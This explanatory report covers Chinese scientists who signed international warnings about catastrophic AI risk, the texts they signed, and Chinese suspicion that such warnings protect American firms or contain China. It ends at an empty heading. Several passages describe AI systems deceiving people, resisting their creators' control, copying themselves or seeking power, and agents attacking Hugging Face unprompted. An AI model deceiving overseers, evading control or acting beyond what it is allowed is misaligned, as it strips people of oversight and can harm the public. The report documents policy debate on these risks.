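# Chinese scientists who signed warnings about catastrophic AI risk, and the suspicion that AI safety serves the West

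## Background: the Chinese debate on AI safety before and after ChatGPT

Since 2023, a small group of senior scientists at Chinese institutions have signed international statements warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Many officials and commentators in China suspect that such warnings are a way for leading American companies to protect their position, or for the United States to hold China back.

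Four of them are especially prominent. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He returned in 2004 after thirty years at American universities to become a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes him as perhaps the most respected computer scientist in the country. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He helped convene the first of the dialogues at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (CHAI, 2023), an announcement from a Berkeley research centre. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. In 2023 he was one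 of seven experts on the science ministry's AI governance committee, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, chaired that committee and advises the State Council, China's cabinet, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

### The risks

Catastrophic risk is the risk of AI causing harm on the scale of mass death or worse. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to develop a dangerous pathogen, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or humanity permanently losing control over its future. An engineered plague that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive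 and could still choose its own course.

When Sheehan wrote in 2024, scientists around the world openly disagreed about how likely such catastrophes were and how soon they might happen. Some people in AI policy also thought the subject distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as bias in sentencing software. So a Chinese expert who doubts the warnings may simply find them far-fetched, without suspecting anyone's motives.

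### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, and even people who know both languages well distinguish the two differently. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, defines safety as protection against harm from AI systems, whether through accidents or misuse, and security as the protection of those systems from attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses different definitions in its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a draft Chinese national standard. There, safety means preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and security means preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. If a terrorist got weapon instructions from a chatbot, Concordia would therefore call it a safety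 problem, while CSET would call it a security problem.

The ambiguity causes the most confusion in official slogans. Chinese leaders have for years repeated a phrase that Sheehan translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". If *anquan* means safety here, engineers should build systems that do not fail dangerously and that their operators can always stop. If it means security, the state should protect the technology from hostile powers and keep it under Chinese control, and "controllable" refers to a government's control of the technology rather than people's control of a machine. Sheehan judges that the leaders' early uses of the phrase referred to national security and sovereign control.

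*Anquan* can also refer to political control of content, a meaning that neither "safety" nor "security" quite conveys. The standard that CSET translated has its own English title, which uses "security" where CSET used "safety". But the first category in its list of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, points out that the final version requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and that one published set of sample questions treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. He warns Western researchers against assuming agreement whenever a Chinese document mentions AI *anquan*. His warning is sound for official documents, but it applies much less to a scientist's statement about human extinction,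 which nobody can mistake for a remark about censorship.

*Anquan* is also the word for "security" in "state security". J. Hellström's *Security*, an entry in Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political terms, explains state security as the protection of Communist Party rule against threats at home and abroad. The Party counts ideological infiltration by "Western hostile forces", including foreign non-governmental organisations, among those threats. An official could therefore see a warning about AI *anquan* that starts with an American non-profit as an *anquan* problem itself.

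### The capture reading and the containment reading

Two suspicions recur in the Chinese debate, and people often voice them together. The capture reading is that leading AI companies promote safety rules to keep competitors out. A large company can afford the testing, licences and lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to. The containment reading is that Western governments and companies use safety warnings and rules to slow China's AI development.

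In the capture reading, a company uses safety rules against its competitors. These may well be other American firms, so an American programmer with no interest in China can believe it. In the containment reading, a state uses the rules against its rival. This reading would still hold if the rules cost American companies a fortune, as long as they cost China more.

The two suspicions combine when the competitor to keep out is Chinese. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay in favour of deliberately slowing companies' development of the most capable AI systems. The essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such measures would serve both Anthropic's commercial interest and Washington's strategic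 interest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) records the Chinese response. The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, of a "Cold War script". Editorials in the *Global Times* and *China Daily* expressed both suspicions, accusing American companies and security officials of smearing China to justify export controls against Chinese firms and regulatory "moats" against American ones.

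Some versions of the containment reading go further. In the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who oppose a slowdown both want to contain China. This charge is so broad that it is hard to see what an American could propose about the pace of AI that would count against it.

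Both readings are about motive, and a bad motive does not make a warning false, since a company can profit from a real danger.

### Discourse power

The suspicion draws on an older idea in Chinese politics, *huayuquan* (话语权), usually translated as "discourse power". It is the ability to decide which subjects matter in international debate and whose words people use to discuss them. The final syllable can mean "right" as well as "power", so the term is also translated as "right to speak". But according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Discursive Power*, Chinese writers on world affairs use it for influence and control much more than for an entitlement.

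The term "discourse power" was once fairly harmless. Chen's *Discourse Power* cites a *People's Daily* commentary from 2000 that used it to discuss the weak position of Asian art beside Western art, and a news agency report from 2003 that used it to discuss the competitiveness of Chinese carmakers. The idea became more urgent after the 2008 unrest in Tibet drew foreign criticism. In May 2021 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that China needed international discourse power to match its national strength. According to *Chinese discourse power* (2022), a report by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, China's leaders believe that Western countries have dominated the world because they possess discourse power.

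The Center for Strategic Translation describes Chinese discussions that treat human rights and "universal values" as tools for legitimising American hegemony rather than as sincere Western beliefs. Its examples do not include AI safety, but anyone who asks whom "universal values" serve could easily ask the same about "a risk to all humanity".

The same idea gives Beijing a reason to join international talks, since a country that stays away lets others choose the wording. Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being shut out of international AI governance. Sheehan lists this among China's possible reasons for signing the Bletchley Declaration, a November 2023 intergovernmental text on AI risk, whether or not its leaders shared the fears in it. Chinese participation in a safety forum is therefore weak evidence of Chinese concern about AI risk.

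### Why professors matter

In the United States, technology executives often dominate the debate over AI policy. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops. Singer and colleagues call these academics "main conduits for policy ideas" and note that Tsinghua in particular combines technical talent with close ties to officials and long experience of working with foreign partners. Tsinghua professors are also central to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

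This access comes with constraints. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. A professor in this system can raise concerns with decision-makers but is badly placed to campaign against them.

China's rules on generative AI give some idea of how much academics can achieve. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which is impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softer wording, while companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for the same thing. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found many of the experts' suggestions in the final version that July. The result was impressive, but the scholars were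 asking for looser rules when the leadership badly wanted economic growth. It doesn't show whether they could win a costly precaution against loss of control.

### From 2020 to the summer of 2023

Some Chinese experts were worried about AI years before ChatGPT. A white paper on AI *anquan*, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated as *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019), opens with a history of unease about AI, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Concordia's first survey of the field, summarized in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (October 2023), dates the earliest warnings from leading Chinese experts to 2016 but treats them as exceptions. More academics took up the subject after the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but neither of China's two main AI conferences held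 a session devoted to it. Yao began to mention safety in public talks around this time, and in 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on catastrophic risk from self-improving systems.

Government documents gave little sign of the same concern. In September 2021 the committee that Xue chaired issued ethical norms for AI, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan sees this as the first hint, though a faint one, that worries about the most advanced systems had reached policymakers, because the norms were non-binding and came from a single ministry. China's first binding AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and then on deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Their main purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of material that infringed citizens'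 rights.

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it became obvious that Chinese developers had fallen behind. At the time, the chip controls looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI development. According to Singer and Sheehan, they eventually had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and the American manufacturer Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

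Catastrophic risk became a common topic among Chinese experts in the same months that Washington was openly restricting China's access to AI hardware. Those who saw the safety warnings as part of an effort to contain China could therefore point to a real hostile policy, whether or not the warnings belonged to it.

Chinese discussion of AI risk became more public in the first half of 2023. Several Chinese experts signed international open letters, and speakers discussed the risks at length at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. According to Concordia's summary, some appealed to "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Chinese concept that resembles the European precautionary principle. This let them argue for caution in domestic terms.

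The largest gathering came in June, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) reports that more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and that Wu Zhaohui, a deputy minister of science, spoke at the opening. BAAI gave a full day to a forum on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The forum opened with a video address by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had just shown China how far behind it was. *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), from the AI news outlet Synced, reports that he called for international standards developed through an inclusive process, verifiable ways of building trust, and cooperation between Chinese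 and American researchers on safety.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, gave the closing remarks. He said superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he had once thought, and he feared that such systems would become extremely good at deceiving people. He said he knew of no example of a much less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had told the same conference that AI was "nowhere near" human-level intelligence and that designers could keep future systems safe by setting their goals properly. Chinese researchers who listened to both men heard two Turing Award winners disagree. That fits badly with the idea that the West has a single position on AI safety, especially since LeCun, the more reassuring of the two, was the one still working for an American technology giant.

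In July the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Zeng Yi and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately, and Zeng warned the Council that advanced AI might lead to human extinction.

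## What the statements say and which Chinese scientists signed them

In May 2023, Zeng Yi signed a statement about the danger of human extinction from AI, two months before he spoke about it at the Security Council. It was one of nine international texts on advanced AI that people at Chinese institutions signed or co-wrote between March 2023 and April 2026. The texts differ so much that we learn little from hearing that a Chinese scientist signed one unless we know which. One is a single sentence with no specific demand, while the signatories of another want to ban building superintelligence.

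### Two texts from the spring of 2023

The earliest statement is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in late March. It called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. The letter warned of a flood of propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, and nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, outside audits, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

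A limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI first, while the developers behind it, including Chinese ones, could have kept catching up. So the letter would have been a poor way to protect the American leader or hold China back, despite its critics' suspicions.

"Some Chinese professionals" signed the pause letter, according to *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a survey by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Anyone could add a name online, and more than 31,000 people did, so a signature there is weaker evidence of a person's standing or commitment than one on the shorter lists that followed.

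The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, took the opposite approach in May and published a single sentence. Its *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement) begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no explanation of how extinction might come about, no demands of companies and no proposal for a particular law. The organisers kept it short because they hoped to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a longer text would have given people more to disagree with.

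The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and their names are near the top of the list. Anyone inclined to think the statement served those companies' interests could easily point to their signatures as support.

TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 people who had signed the statement when it was released. It named Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, but not Andrew Yao or Xue Lan. The Center for AI Safety later published a longer list with at least four more: Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Qin Hongwei of the computer-vision company SenseTime, Zhang Hongyi of ByteDance, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. ByteDance also employs researchers outside China, and the list does not give Zhang Hongyi's location.

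### A paper and a country house

Yao's name appeared on two texts in the same month that autumn. One was an early version of a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use, and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The lead author, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, shared a Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks. Yao is the third author, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue are also authors. The journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024, and Tsinghua's school of public policy put out a full Chinese translation. The earlier version, online in October 2023, called for major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

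The other text came out of the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October. FAR AI, an American safety research non-profit, organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), gives the aim as preventing worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". The Safe AI Forum, a separate organisation, has since taken over the series and, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories. That removes one ground for the capture reading but doesn't address the containment reading, since the organisers are still Western.

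The Ditchley signatories described dangers that were already close and others that were further off. Developers' safety filters were easy to bypass, and AI might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Later systems might "escape human control altogether". Even a system that did what its designers intended could destabilise existing institutions. They wanted governments to:

- register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models;
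- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- make the leading developers submit to independent audits;
- set red lines, and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

Developers would have to satisfy regulators that a model would stay within those lines, and for the most advanced models they would have to do so even during training. The signatories also repeated the paper's figure, saying that leading developers should commit at least a third of their AI research spending to safety and that governments should fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

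Four of the nineteen people on CHAI's published list were at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhang HongJiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI. More than twenty people attended, and Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang Ya-Qin founded, notes that only some of them signed. The list is therefore evidence only of the signers' views, not those of everyone who attended.

### What the Financial Times reported

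Just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the *Financial Times* reported that several Chinese academics due to attend had signed a statement on existential risk. The forum post *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body* quotes the key passage, in which the newspaper wrote that advanced AI "will pose" an existential risk in the coming decades and described calls for an international regulatory body, mandatory registration and audits, instant shutdown procedures, and 30 per cent of research budgets for safety.

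This was the Ditchley statement. Yao and Bengio signed it, the time frame is the same, and the demands match almost point for point. But the newspaper's version is less careful than the original. The newspaper changed one third to 30 per cent and turned the signatories' proposed "international coordination process", which could be as loose as a series of meetings, into a regulatory body with powers of its own. In English, the signatories had also written only that AI "may pose" an existential risk.

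The Chinese text reads 人工智能将对全人类构成生存性风险, "artificial intelligence will pose an existential risk to all humanity", while the English version presents this only as a possibility. Elsewhere in the same paragraph, the translators used 可能 (*keneng*), an ordinary word for "may", to describe the risks of AI helping terrorists and of systems escaping control. Whether or not they meant to, they used the stronger 将 (*jiang*), "will", for the gravest claim. It would be rash to conclude from one word that Yao is more certain of disaster than Bengio, but a critic who quotes the Chinese version to show that the signatories are alarmists is quoting it correctly.

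In the English version, auditors would examine a developer's "information security and model safety". Chinese uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety", so readers must infer from context that the first concerns theft and the second the model's behaviour.

### Red lines in Beijing

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as partner. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) wrote that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and they compared the task ahead with the cooperation that averted nuclear war. At Ditchley they had asked governments to define red lines. Now they proposed five of their own:

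1. An AI system must be unable to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
2. No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
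5. No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The first, fourth and fifth lines concern what a system is *able* to do. A model that could copy itself would violate the first line even if it never tried, and its developer could not defend it by pointing to its good record. A good record would count under the second line, which covers only what a system does.

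To enforce the lines, governments would register models and large training runs, and developers would carry the burden of proof. The one-third share of research budgets appears again. The signatories also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. This clause is perhaps the easiest in the nine texts to read as a threat to China, because an audit that Western governments controlled could shut Chinese products out of foreign markets on safety grounds.

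Thirteen people at Chinese institutions and companies signed it anyway, more than half of the total. They included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* also lists signatories from industry at the meeting, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Tian Tian, head of the AI security company RealAI. It lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The only developers whose staff signed were Chinese, which counts against the suspicion that the red lines were a scheme by Western AI companies to shut out competitors.

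On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes the officials as enthusiastic, but the organisers were describing their own event, and the officials may just have been polite.

### Venice: safety as a public good

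When the group met in Venice in September 2024, its focus had moved from what AI must never do to how countries could trust one another's promises. The full text of its statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The signatories warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities. The statement does not include the word "existential", which they had used at Ditchley and in Beijing.

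They proposed three measures. The first was an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reports, warning thresholds and emergency plans. The second was a requirement that developers whose models passed a set threshold submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers already do this for other dangerous technologies. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before the model was trained further. The third was a set of global funds for research into safety and into ways of checking what developers and governments claim. They said these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, a vaguer target than a third and so one that companies have less reason to object to.

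The research on checking claims could extend to governance mechanisms built into AI chips. The Chinese version includes this passage in full, although the United States had by then been restricting China's supply of advanced chips for almost two years and a Chinese scientist might have objected to foreign-designed monitoring hardware. The signatories added that countries should develop and stress-test such methods jointly so that everyone could trust them. They also kept the idea of tying market access to compliance.

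The group changed the Chinese translation of its central phrase between Ditchley and Venice. Both English texts call AI safety "a global public good". The Ditchley translation was 全球的共同利益, "a common interest of the world", while the Venice translation was 全球公共产品, which uses the standard economic term for a public good. Everyone benefits from a common interest, but a public good in the economic sense is also something nobody has enough reason to pay for alone, because others enjoy it for free. The Venice wording therefore implies an argument for shared funding that was lost in the Ditchley translation. This change brought the Chinese closer to the English, unlike the "will" at Ditchley, which had moved away from it.

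Twelve people at Chinese institutions signed. Fu, Xue and Zeng took part remotely. New signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and younger safety researchers from Shanghai. One copy of the signatory list leaves out Zhang Ya-Qin, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a Venice signatory, and he certainly attended as a convenor. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' report of the event, he said that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements when drawing up policy, but he did not name a document.

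### Shanghai: systems that already resist control

Until the summer of 2025, the group had written about loss of control as something that might happen. At the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, the signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". They cited examples of AI systems deceiving people.

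The demands, as IDAIS summarises them, were that developers should rigorously evaluate their models for safety, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines, others should be able to verify compliance, and an international body should set the standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, rather than adding safety to a finished model.

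The Chinese hosts were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* places the signing on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, the large annual event where China presents its AI industry and diplomacy. Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, covered it for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language news site associated with the *Global Times*. The article repeats the warning that systems more intelligent than people could escape human control, and does not suggest a Western plot. Gu contrasts the Beijing text, which was meant to restrain the industry, with the Shanghai statement's focus on alignment and control. The contrast is fair, although the Shanghai statement kept the red lines.

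The list of Chinese signatories was the longest yet, with fifteen names. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu signed again. Wei Kai and Hu Naying were the first to sign from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, where Wei directs the AI institute. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, also signed for the first time. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted. He is not listed as a signatory, but two of his researchers signed.

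### A prohibition in October, hackers in April

Three months later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes the most drastic demand. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in force until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. The introduction mentions lost jobs, lost liberties, national security and possible human extinction.

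The Future of Life Institute's newsletter names Yao among the scientists who signed. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin. The newsletter also mentions an AI company executive called Peng Zhang, who is probably the Zhipu chief executive from the Beijing list. Both conditions for lifting the prohibition are hard to meet, and developers cannot gain "strong public buy-in" through laboratory work. Russell, who also signed, reads the text more mildly. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he says that it is no ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin may or may not share that reading.

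The next statement the two men signed was about the use of AI by criminals and terrorists. It came from the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The signatories expect that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, and could use them against hospitals, water supplies or power grids. They also worry about biological attacks, and write that frontier systems already outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

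The demands are more practical than those in any earlier text. The signatories say governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and should put this into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. Defenders should get early access to new models so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Companies should check the identity of users of the most dangerous models, and governments should require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. The signatories consider delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Many Chinese developers release their models in this form, so the recommendation would burden them.

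Loss of control comes up once, in the closing paragraph, which presents trouble in cyberspace as a warning of this and other later risks. The statement names the United States and China as having "a particular responsibility for coordination". A common enemy who belongs to neither government is an easier subject for both than a race between them, which may be why the organisers chose it, though the signatories cite the urgency of the threat.

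The English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one defines them as actors who operate without government authorisation. A private hacking firm under contract to a state would meet only the English definition, which is relevant because China and the United States have accused each other of cyberattacks for years. The closing appeal also contains an error in one of the two languages. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

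The last two dialogues are worrying when compared with the Beijing red lines. The Shanghai finding on deception comes close to the fifth line. The London signatories' statements about pathogens and hacking come close to the third and fourth. Yet the London text does not mention red lines, and nobody there proposed the immediate shutdown that the Ditchley signatories had wanted for any system that crossed one.

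### Who signed what

The table covers the four scientists this report began with and four others whose signatures follow a different pattern. "No" means the person is not on the published list of signatories or authors. A question mark means only that the signature is unconfirmed. The table omits the pause letter because its Chinese signatories are hard to identify.

| | CAIS, May 2023 | Ditchley, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | *Science*, May 2024 | Venice, Sep 2024 | Shanghai, Jul 2025 | Superintelligence, Oct 2025 | London, Apr 2026 |
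|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Yao | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| Fu Ying | ? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Zhang HongJiang | ? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| Tian Tian | ? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | ? |
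| Zhang Peng | ? | No | Yes | No | No | No | Probably | ? |

Zhang Ya-Qin signed everything in the table, including the one-sentence CAIS statement, which the heads of the American laboratories also signed, and the prohibition that would stop those laboratories from building the systems they say they are building. Yao's record is almost the same. He signed the prohibition, which makes the most severe demands, but TechNode did not count him among the Chinese experts who signed the CAIS statement, the mildest of the texts. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that both men signed the London declaration.

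Xue and Fu joined in Beijing, when the dialogue brought in more people who work on governance and diplomacy. Both kept signing through Shanghai, including the claim there that existing systems resist control. Zeng was among the first to sign a statement on extinction, and he signed at Ditchley, in Beijing and in Venice, but he is not on the Shanghai list. The change of host may explain his absence. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI signed when it was the local partner, two signed in Venice, and none signed in Shanghai, where people from that city's institutions filled the list. A missing name may be due to the lack of an invitation or a travel conflict as easily as a disagreement.

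The companies represented changed even more from one statement to the next. Zhipu had a signatory in Beijing and another in Venice, StepFun had one in Shanghai, and ByteDance's head of research signed only in Beijing. None of the texts is a company pledge, and a signatory's job title does not commit the employer to anything. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or DeepSeek appears on any of the four lists from Ditchley to Shanghai, so even the Beijing red lines, which had the most support from Chinese industry, lacked signatories from several of the companies they would bind.

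## The argument that AI safety warnings protect American companies and contain China

None of the nine texts calls for restrictions aimed at China. Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 does, and Chinese officials, newspapers and researchers responded by attacking the motives behind it. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Those who warn about AI are ahead in building it.
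2. The rules they want would bind those who are behind.
3. They couple the warning with measures against China.
4. So the warning serves to protect their lead.

The capture reading can do without the third premise, but the containment reading depends on it.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this could outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

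He proposed three steps, with model training continuing throughout. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

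Amodei had changed his mind. In January he had thought a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to the French journal Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). The journal's editors noted that no laboratory had made such a unilateral commitment before, and that the commitment was modest.

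Amodei proposed stronger measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against chip smuggling, remote access to data centres outside China, and distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a reprinted *Global Times* report, quotes him as writing that these measures, if America carried them out well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" during the three to five years that mattered most. Its reporters counted twelve mentions of China in his essay. Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation.

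In February Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. In May it published a policy article on how tighter chip controls and other measures might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), published in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, replied that the company was protecting its profits.

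According to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (June 2026), 50 million tokens (the fragments of words by which developers bill for text) cost two to three times as much from Anthropic as from OpenAI, and dozens of times as much as from DeepSeek. A company with prices that high has an obvious commercial reason to want its Chinese rivals short of chips. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai made the point more gently about an earlier policy essay by Amodei. They noted that the essay went well beyond technical risk to propose a coalition of American allies that would coordinate on AI risk and tighten chip controls together, and said readers should bear Anthropic's own position in mind.

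### The official replies

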